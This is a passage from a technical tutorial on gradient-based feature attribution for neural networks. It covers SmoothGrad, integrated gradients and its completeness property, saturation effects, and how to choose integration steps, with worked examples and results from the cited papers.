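Sarpong and Commey also state, too strictly, that gradient times input satisfies completeness only when the model is linear. ReLU(x1 + x2) isn't linear, but at (1, 1) its contributions are 1 and 1, which add up to the output of 2. The next section covers the networks that behave this way.

### Gradients that change from point to point

In a deep network, the slope can vary greatly between inputs that look identical. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image's pixel values by a tiny amount in a random direction and tracked the partial derivatives for the colours of one pixel. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. Ancona and colleagues found a related problem in the image classifier Inception V3, where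 all the gradient-based methods they tested produced noisy maps and were poor at predicting even the sign of a pixel's effect.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) offer a partial explanation in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They prove that in a plain ReLU network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. With 24 layers, the correlation is less than one in ten million. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L when the network also normalizes its activations. The result holds for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to decrease during training. The result also concerns pairs of inputs that activate largely different sets of neurons, so two nearly identical images should have more similar gradients than the theorem indicates.

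A small ripple in a function can make the gradient at a single point useless for estimating a feature's contribution. Take f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x), with baseline 0 and input 1. The ripple changes the output by at most 0.01, and the output rises by 1.008 between the baseline and the input. The slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. At x = 1 it is about 6.6, so multiplying the gradient by the change in input gives an estimate of about 6.6.

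The remedy Smilkov and colleagues propose, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) · sum of the gradients at x + ε_1, …, x + ε_n

Each ε_k is drawn independently from Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The SmoothGrad paper recommends setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. It also reports that SmoothGrad was more coherent than the raw gradient on a random sample of 200 images. All three conclusions come from looking at the maps. SmoothGrad requires n forward and backward passes.

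In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is wide enough for the fluctuations to cancel, so the average approaches a slope of 1. But 50 samples are too few to measure that slope, because individual slopes typically deviate from 1 by about 7, and the average of 50 still deviates by about 1. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a general bound on the number of samples needed. The bound quadruples when the permitted error is halved, and grows only logarithmically with the number of features. In their experiments, far fewer samples than this were enough.

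### What the smoothed gradient estimates

With enough samples, SmoothGrad converges to the exact gradient of the model's average output under noise, which is a different function from the model itself. Sarpong and Commey note that this holds only if the gradients are averaged with their signs. Averaging absolute values doesn't give the gradient of any smoothed model, and in the ripple example it would give 6.4 instead of 1 because the positive and negative swings no longer cancel.

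Agarwal and colleagues prove that the signed average also equals the slopes of the best linear fit to the model's outputs on the noisy inputs. For feature i, this slope is the covariance between the output and the feature's noisy value, divided by σ². An analyst could therefore estimate the slopes without gradients, but the bound Agarwal and colleagues give on the number of samples for this method grows slightly faster than the number of features. *GLIME* (2023) shows that, for a differentiable model, the slopes approach the ordinary gradient as σ approaches zero.

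SmoothGrad is still a rate of change, so the analyst has to multiply it by the difference from the baseline to estimate a change in output. This product has most of the ordinary gradient's problems because the noisy copies stay near the input. For example, take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0 and noise of σ = 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2. Only the copies that fall below 1, about 0.6% of them, have a non-zero slope, so the estimate is about 0.012, while the true difference is 1. A larger σ would put more copies below 1, but the average would then describe inputs further from the one being explained.

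Smoothing doesn't correct the curvature error either. For the example function with σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad times the difference gives about (0, 2.08, 4). The value for x3 stays at twice the single-feature difference because the slope rises steadily, so averaging it over noise on both sides of the input gives the slope at the input.

### Questions about small changes

The raw gradient is the right tool for questions about small changes to the input, such as where to invest the next dollar. Ancona and colleagues also mention adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier fail. A zero gradient in a saturated region is correct for such questions. At x = 2, for example, slightly raising or lowering x does not change 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

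The function determines how small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect accurately. In the example function, raising x3 from 1 to 1.01 increases the output by 0.0402, and the gradient predicts 0.04. In the ripple example, the gradient's prediction is already inaccurate for a change of 0.01.

Ranking features by their raw gradients also assumes that one unit of each feature is a comparable change. This is reasonable for pixels on a common scale, but not for income in dollars and age in years. The analyst can instead choose a realistic small step for each feature and multiply the partial derivative by that step. A feature that only changes in whole numbers, such as the number of missed payments, may have no small step, so it is safer to change the number and rerun the model.

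## Averaging gradients between baseline and input

Multiplying the gradient at the input by the difference from the baseline goes wrong when the slope changes between the two points. Integrated gradients (IG) uses the average slope along the way instead. All the features move together in a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x, and a number α between 0 and 1 records how far they have moved. At α = 0.3, every feature has covered 30% of its distance d_i = x_i − x'_i. The contribution of feature i is

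IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(x' + α(x − x')) dα

The integral runs over an interval of length 1, so it is just the average of the partial derivative along the line.

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient at the input gave a contribution of 0. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the true difference in output, 1. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives 2 for this example, which is what one gets by multiplying the slope of 1 by the distance without averaging.

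The examples in this section are simple enough to integrate exactly. For a real network, software has to approximate the average from a limited number of points on the line, which a later section covers.

### Why the contributions add up

The proof of completeness takes three lines. Let φ(α) = F(x' + α·d) be the output at position α on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

φ'(α) = d_1·∂F/∂x_1 + … + d_n·∂F/∂x_n

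with all the partial derivatives taken at that position. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives IG_1 + … + IG_n. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives φ(1) − φ(0), which is the total difference F(x) − F(x').

If the input and baseline differ in only one feature, IG therefore assigns that feature exactly the difference between the two outputs. For the ripple function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) from the previous section, the gradient at the input gave about 6.6, while IG gives the correct 1.008.

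The proof requires F to be continuous and the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point on the line. Isolated kinks in a ReLU network do not affect the integral, because a single point adds nothing to it. But the line can run along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the two features are equal at every point and neither partial derivative exists. Software still returns an answer, which can depend on how the programmer wrote the function. Under the common convention that the slope of ReLU at zero is 0, ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives contributions of (0, 1) and ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives (1, 0), although both expressions equal the maximum. Exact ties along a whole line are unlikely with measured data, but they can occur when one feature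 is a copy of another.

### One formula for three estimators

As the previous section mentioned, Ancona and colleagues describe occlusion, too, in terms of an average partial derivative. All three estimators therefore have the same form:

contribution of feature i = (x_i − x'_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i over a set of points

They differ only in the points.

| Estimator | Points in the average |
|---|---|
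| Gradient times difference | The input alone |
| Occlusion | The edge on which only feature i moves and the others stay at their input values |
| IG | The diagonal on which all features move together |

With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Occlusion uses the two sides that meet at the input, one for each feature, and integrated gradients uses the diagonal.

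For a linear function, the partial derivatives are constant, so all three estimators give the same result. For x1² + x2², each partial derivative varies only with its own feature, so its average is the same along the edge and the diagonal. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, occlusion and IG therefore both give (1, 1), while gradient times difference gives (2, 2). Occlusion and IG differ only when features interact, because the partial derivative for one feature then depends on whether the others stay at their input values or move too.

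In the example function, F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 2·x2·x3², all three features equal α on the diagonal. The ReLU receives 1 − 2α, which is positive until α = ½. The first part therefore has a slope of 1 in both x1 and x2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, an average of ½ for each. The second part has slopes of 2·x3² = 2α² in x2 and 4·x2·x3 = 4α² in x3. The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so these slopes average 2/3 and 4/3. All the distances are 1, which gives

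IG = (½, ½ + 2/3, 4/3) = (½, 7/6, 4/3)

The table compares the estimators with the true differences, which are the single-feature differences in the first three rows and the total difference in the last.

| | Gradient times difference | Occlusion | IG | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| x2 | 2 | 2 | 7/6 | 2 |
| x3 | 4 | 2 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Occlusion matches every single-feature difference but not the total. IG matches only the total, and gradient times difference matches only the single-feature differences for x1 and x2.

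### How IG divides a joint effect

An IG value doesn't measure how the output would change if a feature were missing. In the example, x1 receives ½, although setting it to zero changes nothing. The reverse happens with min(x1, x2), which Sundararajan and colleagues consider at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Since x1 is the smaller feature along the whole line, IG attributes all of the output to x1 and none to x2. Yet setting x2 to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

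For quadratic functions, there is an exact formula for the gap between IG and the single-feature difference. Let H_ij be the second derivative that measures how fast the slope in x_i changes with x_j. In a quadratic function, these are constants. At position α on the line, each feature j is still (1 − α)·d_j away from its input value, so the partial derivative for feature i is

g_i − (1 − α)·(H_i1·d_1 + … + H_in·d_n)

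where g_i is the partial derivative at the input. The average of 1 − α is ½. Multiplying by d_i and separating the term for feature i itself gives

IG_i = g_i·d_i − ½·H_ii·d_i² − ½·(sum over j ≠ i of H_ij·d_i·d_j)

The first two terms are the single-feature difference from the Taylor formula in the previous section, which is exact for a quadratic function. Therefore

IG_i = single-feature difference − ½·(sum over j ≠ i of H_ij·d_i·d_j)

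Each product H_ij·d_i·d_j is the joint effect of features i and j. Occlusion includes the full joint effect in each feature's contribution, while IG includes half in each and so counts it only once in total.

Suppose a shop's revenue is its price times the number of sales. The price rises from $10 to $11 and sales rise from 100 to 120, so revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,320. Undoing only the price change would lower revenue by $120, and undoing only the change in sales would lower it by $220. These add up to $340, which is $20 too much, because both figures include the extra dollar on the 20 extra sales. IG gives $110 to price and $210 to sales, which add up to the actual increase of $320. The $110 is the right figure for a breakdown of that increase, but someone deciding whether to reverse the price rise while sales stay at 120 needs the $120.

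The equal split doesn't hold for all functions. For a product of powers with a zero baseline, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG divides the value in proportion to the exponents. In 2·x2·x3², the exponents are 1 and 2, so the value of 2 splits into 2/3 for x2 and 4/3 for x3. In their example, one feature has exponent 100 and the other has exponent 1, and IG gives the first 100/101 of the output. They consider this fairer than an equal split because the first feature appears 100 times in the product.

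That argument is weaker when a feature has no meaningful intermediate values. Suppose x3 is a flag that is always 0 or 1. Then x3² equals x3, so 2·x2·x3² and 2·x2·x3 agree on all real data. But IG gives (2/3, 4/3) for the first and (1, 1) for the second. The difference comes entirely from the model's behavior at values such as x3 = 0.4, which never occur.

When the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, IG instead divides the output's change in proportion to the features' values. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, it attributes ¼ of the first part of the example function to x1 and ¾ to x2, although either feature alone would raise that part to its maximum of 1.

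The sum shows none of this. Sarpong and Commey point out that completeness is a theorem about IG, not a hypothesis about a particular model or dataset, so the contributions would add up even for a badly trained network or a poorly chosen baseline. Other routes from the baseline to the input divide the same total differently. If the features of the example function move from 0 to 1 one at a time, first x1, then x2, then x3, the output rises by 1, 0 and 2. In the opposite order, x2 receives all 3 and the others receive nothing. Both lists add up to 3, as the IG values do. A later section explains why one might prefer the straight line. The sum can still help check that the software has approximated the average accurately, although it would miss errors that cancel between features.

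### When one gradient is enough

For some networks, the gradient is the same at every point on the line, so averaging it is unnecessary. The previous section gave the example of ReLU(x1 + x2), which isn't linear but whose gradient times input adds up to the output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, identify the property behind this. Multiplying the whole input by a positive number α multiplies the output by the same number:

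F(αx) = α·F(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i gives

α·∂F/∂x_i(αx) = α·∂F/∂x_i(x)

Dividing by α shows that the partial derivative at αx equals the one at x. With a zero baseline, IG averages the gradient over the points αx, so the average equals the gradient at the input, and IG equals gradient times input.

A ReLU network has this property if its layers have no biases, the constants a layer normally adds after multiplying its inputs by weights. Without biases, scaling the input scales the numbers going into every ReLU by the same factor, so none of them changes sign and no ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the input. Average pooling and max pooling, which summarize neighbouring values by their mean or maximum, preserve the property. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the 1 inside the ReLU is a bias, and it creates the kink that makes the gradient at x = 2 useless. The softmax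 attention in most current language models doesn't scale this way either, so the shortcut doesn't apply to them.

Hesse and colleagues also cover functions for which F(αx) = α^k·F(x). The gradient at αx is then α^(k−1) times the gradient at x. The average of α^(k−1) along the line is 1/k, so IG is gradient times input divided by k. The second part of the example function, 2·x2·x3², has k = 3. Its gradient times input is 2 for x2 and 4 for x3, and dividing by 3 gives the 2/3 and 4/3 found above.

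To test the result, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and a version of ResNet-50) with and without biases. They measured how much gradient times input differed from a numerical approximation of IG.

| Network | Difference from IG, with biases | Difference from IG, without biases | Top-5 accuracy, with and without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.2%, 78.5% |
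| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.4%, 90.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.6%, 91.1% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from the numerical approximation. With biases, gradient times input is a very poor substitute for IG in these networks. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, but this doesn't help explain an existing network, because removing its biases would change the function it computes. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking the loss of accuracy for each new architecture. They also note that the method is tied to the zero baseline, which generally gives low scores to features close to zero.

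The time saving is largest when a developer uses attributions during training, for example to penalize a model for relying on the wrong features. Expected Gradients is a variant of IG that averages over several baselines. Hesse and colleagues estimate that, for ResNet-50, Expected Gradients with 32 samples would take about 130 times as long as the single gradient.

Even when a single gradient gives the exact IG value for a feature, that value can differ from the change in output when only that feature is set to its baseline. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2), which has no bias, outputs 1 at (2, 1). With a baseline of zero, IG gives 2 to x1 and −1 to x2, but setting x1 to zero lowers the output by only 1 because ReLU cannot output a negative number.

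### Gradients from the flat part of the path

IG includes both the part of the line where the output rises, which the gradient at the input can miss, and the part where the output is flat. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much each part contributes. They used 2,500 ImageNet photos, the classifiers Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, a zero baseline and 200 integration steps. For each photo, they split the line at the first point where the correct class's logit had made 90% of its total rise, and computed the integral separately on each side.

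| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the cut (α) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Absolute contributions after the cut, relative to those before it | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Similarity of full IG to the part before the cut | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of full IG to the part after the cut | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are identical up to a positive scale factor. By completeness, the contributions after the cut add up to only 10% of the total difference. But their absolute values were about twice as large as those of the contributions before the cut, and the finished map was more similar to the later contributions than to the earlier ones. Moving the cut to 99% of the rise lowered the ratio, but it was still 1.6 for Inception-v3.

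These numbers are compatible because a flat output doesn't imply a zero gradient. The output stays constant along the line whenever the products d_i·∂F/∂x_i add up to zero, and large positive and negative products can cancel. Whether such products are noise or real effects depends on the model. Consider

G(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 3·x1 − 3·x2

at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. On the diagonal, G rises from 0 to 1 by α = ½ and then stays there. The partial derivatives on the flat half are 3 and −3, and they describe real effects. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x2 to zero raises it by 3.

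Miglani and colleagues found signs that the late gradients in image classifiers are mostly less useful. They compared full IG with Left-IG, which keeps only the part before the cut. To test each ranking, they removed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels separately and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the ranking better separates important pixels from unimportant ones. On Inception-v3, Left-IG scored 0.28, full IG 0.25 and the part after the cut 0.16, and the order was the same on the other two networks. Left-IG also changed less when they slightly perturbed the image.

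Later researchers mostly accepted the diagnosis and looked for better remedies. *IG2* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path that leaves the flat region sooner, as a later section explains. Walker and colleagues keep the line but multiply each gradient by φ'(α), the rate at which the output is changing at that point. On 5,000 ImageNet photos, with three networks and four tests, Left-IG beat IG in all 12 comparisons, and their method beat both. Their method does not satisfy completeness even for a linear function, although they state that it does. For F(x) = x/2 between 0 and 1, their formula gives ½·½ = ¼, while the output changes by ½.

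Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, give the general reason. If each gradient has a weight g(α), as in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025), then

total difference − sum of contributions = ∫₀¹ (1 − g(α))·φ'(α) dα

Left-IG gives gradients a weight of 1 before the cut and 0 after it, so its attributions omit 10% of the total difference. The simplest version of the method that Kamalov and colleagues propose weights gradients by α, which favours those near the input, while Left-IG favours those near the baseline. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, weighting by α gives ¼, while unweighted integrated gradients gives 1.

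Kamalov and colleagues justify the weights by showing that they reduce the variance caused by random gradient noise to a third of its original value. But if the true slope is constant, the weights also halve the contribution, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its original value, so the result is noisier relative to its size. They tested the method on three simple functions with added artificial noise, not on a trained network.

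*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) avoids the completeness problem by dividing up the output's change instead of reweighting the gradients. At each step along the line, features with larger squared gradients get larger shares of the change, and a temperature setting controls how unequal the shares are. The shares at each step add up to 1, so the contributions add up to the total difference, and a step on which the output doesn't change contributes nothing. In tests that added or removed pixels in order of their rank, the method beat plain IG in 17 of 18 comparisons on six ImageNet classifiers, but plain IG had the best overall score on one test with ResNet101. The new maps were also far more stable, although Myana and colleagues caution that stability and low noise don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

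Because all the shares are positive, every feature receives positive credit when the output rises, including those that lower it. The function G shows what this remedy and the others can do to a real effect on a flat stretch. Here the cut for Left-IG is at α = ½, where G reaches its final value, and the temperature is 3, the setting that Myana and colleagues recommend.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
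|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature difference | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| IG | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Left-IG | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradients weighted by φ'(α), Walker and colleagues | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Shares of the output change, Myana and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |

Left-IG matches the total difference of 1 but understates both effects, and the last method makes x2 look almost irrelevant. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the line, and comparing IG with Left-IG if the flat part contributes a lot. If the two disagree on a feature, setting that feature to its baseline and rerunning the model shows whether it has an effect of its own. Doing this for x2 raises the output from 1 to 4.

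## Choosing the number and placement of integration steps

Unlike the examples in the previous section, trained networks can rarely be integrated by hand, so software computes the gradient at a limited number of points on the line between baseline and input and averages the results. The number of points needed depends on how much the gradient changes along the line. The usual test checks whether the contributions add up to the difference in the network's output between baseline and input, but they can pass even when one of them is wrong by a fifth.

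### From the integral to a sum

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose positions α_1, …, α_m between 0 and 1, and weights w_1, …, w_m that add up to 1.
2. For each position α_k, build the input x' + α_k(x − x') and run a forward and a backward pass to get all the partial derivatives there.
3. For each feature, take the weighted average of its partial derivatives and multiply it by x_i − x'_i.
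4. Run the model on x and x', and compare the sum of the contributions with F(x) − F(x').

Each integration step computes the gradient at one position on the path from the baseline to the input. The steps don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, but m steps still take about m times the computation of a single gradient.

The common rules differ only in their positions and weights.

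| Rule | Positions | Weights | Error if the gradient is smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoints | 0, 1/m, …, (m − 1)/m | 1/m each | Proportional to 1/m |
| Right endpoints | 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 | 1/m each | Proportional to 1/m |
| Midpoint | 1/(2m), 3/(2m), …, (2m − 1)/(2m) | 1/m each | Proportional to 1/m² |
| Trapezoid | 0, 1/m, …, 1 (m + 1 points) | 1/m each, but half that at 0 and 1 | Proportional to 1/m² |
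| Gauss-Legendre | From a table, denser near 0 and 1 | From a table | Zero for polynomials of degree up to 2m − 1 |

The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues published uses right endpoints. With m = 1, it reduces to gradient times difference.

An endpoint rule treats the gradient as constant over each interval of width 1/m. If the gradient changes at rate r, its value at one end differs from its average over the interval by about r/(2m), so doubling m halves the error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) uses this estimate to decide where to put the points, as described below. The midpoint rule uses the gradient at the middle of each interval, which is too high for one half and too low for the other by about the same amount. These errors mostly cancel, leaving only the error due to the gradient's curvature, so doubling m divides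 the error by four. The trapezoid rule averages the left and right sums, whose main errors have opposite signs and cancel.

The Gauss-Legendre rule sets the positions and weights together so that the result is exact for polynomials of the highest possible degree. Two equally weighted points, at α ≈ 0.211 and α ≈ 0.789, are enough for the slopes of 2α² and 4α² in the second part of the example function, because the squares of the two positions average exactly 1/3, the integral of α² from 0 to 1.

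For the whole example function at (1, 1, 1), with m = 10 and the slope of ReLU at zero taken as 0, the rules give:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoints | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 2.71 |
| Right endpoints | 0.40 | 1.17 | 1.54 | 3.11 |
| Midpoint | 0.50 | 1.165 | 1.33 | 2.995 |
| Trapezoid (11 gradients) | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 2.91 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 0.50 | 1.167 | 1.333 | 3.00 |
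| Exact IG | 0.50 | 1.167 | 1.333 | 3 |

### Jumps in the gradient

The error rates in the first table assume a smooth gradient. In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. If a jump of size J falls inside an interval, the gradient values at the interval's ends or midpoint don't determine where it occurred. An endpoint rule can therefore be off by up to J/m, and the midpoint and trapezoid rules by up to J/(2m). The error of all these rules is then proportional to 1/m, as is that of the Gauss-Legendre rule.

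The slope for x1 has such a jump, from 1 before α = ½ to 0 from there on. Only four of the ten right endpoints lie before ½, which gives a contribution of 0.40. Five of the ten midpoints do, which gives the exact value of 0.50, but only because the kink is in the middle of the line. At the input (1.5, 1.5, 1), the kink moves to α = ⅓, and the exact contribution of x1 is 1.5 · ⅓ = 0.5. Ten midpoints then give 0.45 and ten Gauss-Legendre points give 0.53, while three midpoints happen to give exactly 0.5.

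In trained networks, too, accuracy can change erratically with the number of steps, m. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, describe cases in which 5 steps gave very accurate results but 4 or 6 gave very poor ones. An accurate result at one value of m is therefore weak evidence that m is large enough.

The midpoint and trapezoid rules still have an advantage when there are many jumps. With an endpoint rule, the sign of the jump determines the sign of the error, so if the gradient mostly decreases along the line, the errors mostly add up. With the midpoint and trapezoid rules, the error can be positive or negative depending on where in the interval the jump occurs, so errors from different jumps tend to cancel.

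Many current language models use smooth activation functions, so their gradients have no jumps. But the faster error rates apply only once the intervals are shorter than the distance over which the gradient changes. For the ripple function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) from the section on gradients, with baseline 0 and input 1, the exact contribution is 1.008. Ten right endpoints give about −0.7, and 159 give about 9.5. The second estimate is worse because the spacing of 1/159 is almost exactly one period of the ripple, so most of the points land where the function is steep.

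### What the completeness gap measures

Adding up the contributions leaves only φ'(α), the rate at which the output changes along the line, as in the proof of completeness. The completeness gap therefore equals the rule's error in averaging this one function. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this for right endpoints and functions with continuous derivatives in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. The algebra is the same for the other rules.

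Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the contributions approximately add up to the total difference, and increasing m if they don't. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%. But errors in different features can cancel. With ten right endpoints, the errors in the example are −0.10 for x1, +0.003 for x2 and +0.207 for x3. They add up to 0.11, which is 3.7% of the total difference of 3, so the result is within 5% even though x1 is 20% too low and x3 is 15.5% too high. The absolute errors add up to 0.31, or about 10% of the total difference. As Swain and Singhi point out, the gap between the summed contributions and the total difference is only a lower bound on the sum of the absolute errors.

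The gap can be zero even when every contribution is wrong. For F(x1, x2) = x1 + x1² − x2² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the squares cancel on the diagonal and the output is α, so φ' is 1 everywhere and every rule gives the correct sum. The exact contributions are 2 and −1, but a single right endpoint gives 3 and −2, which also add up to 1.

Image classifiers can come close to this situation on the nearly flat part of the line, where Miglani and colleagues found large contributions that cancel out. Integration errors there can be large for individual pixels but barely affect the sum.

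A relative gap is also unreliable when the output at the input is close to the output at the baseline, because dividing by such a small difference can turn a negligible error into a gap of several hundred per cent. In that case, dividing by the sum of the absolute contributions is better.

### Doubling the number of steps

A stronger test is to recompute the contributions with twice as many steps and compare the results feature by feature. If the error is proportional to 1/m, doubling m halves it, so the change between the two results is about as large as the remaining error. If the error is proportional to 1/m², the remaining error is about a third of the change.

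Right endpoints on the example function behave as predicted:

| m | x1 | x2 | x3 | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 1.170 | 1.540 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 0.450 | 1.168 | 1.435 | 1.8% |
| 40 | 0.475 | 1.167 | 1.384 | 0.9% |
| 80 | 0.488 | 1.167 | 1.358 | 0.4% |
| Exact | 0.500 | 1.167 | 1.333 | 0 |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 raises x1's contribution by 0.05 and lowers x3's by 0.105. At 20 steps, the remaining errors are 0.05 for x1 and 0.102 for x3. An analyst who wants every contribution to change by less than 5% would stop at 80 steps, although 10 steps would have passed the completeness check.

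With endpoint and trapezoid rules, doubling m requires only m new gradients, because the points for 2m are the points for m plus the m midpoints between them. The software can keep the old sum and average it with the midpoint sum. For x3, this gives (1.54 + 1.33)/2 = 1.435. The midpoint and Gauss-Legendre rules use entirely new points for 2m, so comparing m with 2m takes 3m gradients instead of about 2m.

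Comparing only the order of the features is too weak a check. In the example, a single right endpoint gives contributions of 0, 2 and 4 for x1, x2 and x3. These values are inaccurate, but they rank the features in the same order as exact IG. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) also warn in *XU-RS* that stable rankings can hide inaccurate values. This doesn't matter if the analyst needs only the ranking, but it does if they want to say that one feature contributed twice as much as another.

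### Comparing the approximation with exact values

Doubling the number of steps gives an estimate of the error without requiring the exact value. For ReLU networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to compute IG exactly, apart from rounding. The gradient is constant between kinks on the line from the baseline to the input, so it is enough to compute one gradient per piece of the line and weight it by the length of the piece.

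Their algorithm finds the pieces layer by layer. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input to each unit in the first ReLU layer changes at a constant rate, so the point where it crosses zero is easy to calculate. These crossings cut the line into pieces. Each piece is still straight when it enters the next layer, where the algorithm cuts it again at any new crossings. The first part of the example function has a single crossing, at α = ½, so it needs only one gradient from each half of the line.

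Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact IG for three image classifiers on all the test images of CIFAR10, a collection of small photos, using a black baseline. They compared it with the usual sum, taken with enough steps for the contributions to add up to approximately the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. They also measured how many steps each integration rule needed to come within 5% of exact IG and stay there with up to five more steps.

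| Network | Error at the step count from the completeness check | Pieces for exact IG | Left endpoints | Right endpoints | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The first column of results is the best evidence that the completeness check can be too lenient in practice. Part of the reason may be that people try one step count after another and stop at the first that passes, which tends to be one where the errors happen to cancel.

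In the other columns, a few hundred steps or fewer were enough on average, although the line crossed thousands of pieces. These averages leave out images that needed over 1,000 steps, so they understate the number of steps required. The trapezoid rule needed the fewest steps on average, but for every network it was less accurate than the endpoint rules on some images.

Exact IG is practical for small networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend using it on a test set to find how many steps a network needs, then using that number for new inputs. Exact IG doesn't work for most current architectures because it requires a piecewise linear network. Swain and Singhi note that layer normalization and attention, both standard in language models, aren't piecewise linear. They also consider computing about 14,000 gradients per image impractical when computation is limited.

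Another way to get exact values is to change the network. Feng and colleagues replace the ReLUs of a graph network, whose inputs are nodes joined by links, with the activation z + θz², where θ is a learned number. Each block with this activation at most doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network computes. After four blocks the degree is at most 16, so the partial derivatives have degree at most 15, and eight Gauss-Legendre points integrate them exactly. In their tests, the gap with eight points was as small as the hardware's rounding errors.

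The new networks were less accurate than the standard ones on four of five datasets, by less than one percentage point, and more accurate on the fifth. The guarantee covers the logit but not the probability, because softmax isn't a polynomial. On these networks, ordinary IG did almost as well as the exact version in tests that removed or kept the highest-ranked nodes. Feng and colleagues used 50 points for IG in their removal tests, so the remaining numerical error probably made little difference to which nodes IG ranked highest.

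### Placing the steps where the gradient changes

With a fixed budget, it makes sense to put more points where the gradient changes quickly. For left endpoints, Swain and Singhi bound the error by

½ · (sum over intervals of |rate of change of the gradient| × width²)

For a given number of points, this bound is smallest when the width of each interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the gradient's rate of change there. Where the gradient changes four times as fast, the intervals should be half as wide. If the gradient changes at a steady rate over the first fifth of the line and is constant afterwards, putting nearly all the points in that fifth cuts the error to about a fifth of what even spacing gives.

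RiemannOpt, the method that Swain and Singhi built on this bound, measures the gradients of 200 images at 128 evenly spaced points. It averages the gradients' rates of change over all pixels and images, then searches for the step positions that minimize the bound. These positions depend on the model and the type of path, so the same set works for every later image. On InceptionV3, the gradients changed fastest around α = 0.1, where the darkened image first becomes bright enough for the model to recognize. Plots for individual images had similar shapes, which supports using one set of positions for every image.

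They tested the method on about 40,000 ImageNet photos that the model classified correctly. The table gives the average relative completeness gap.

| Steps | Evenly spaced | RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

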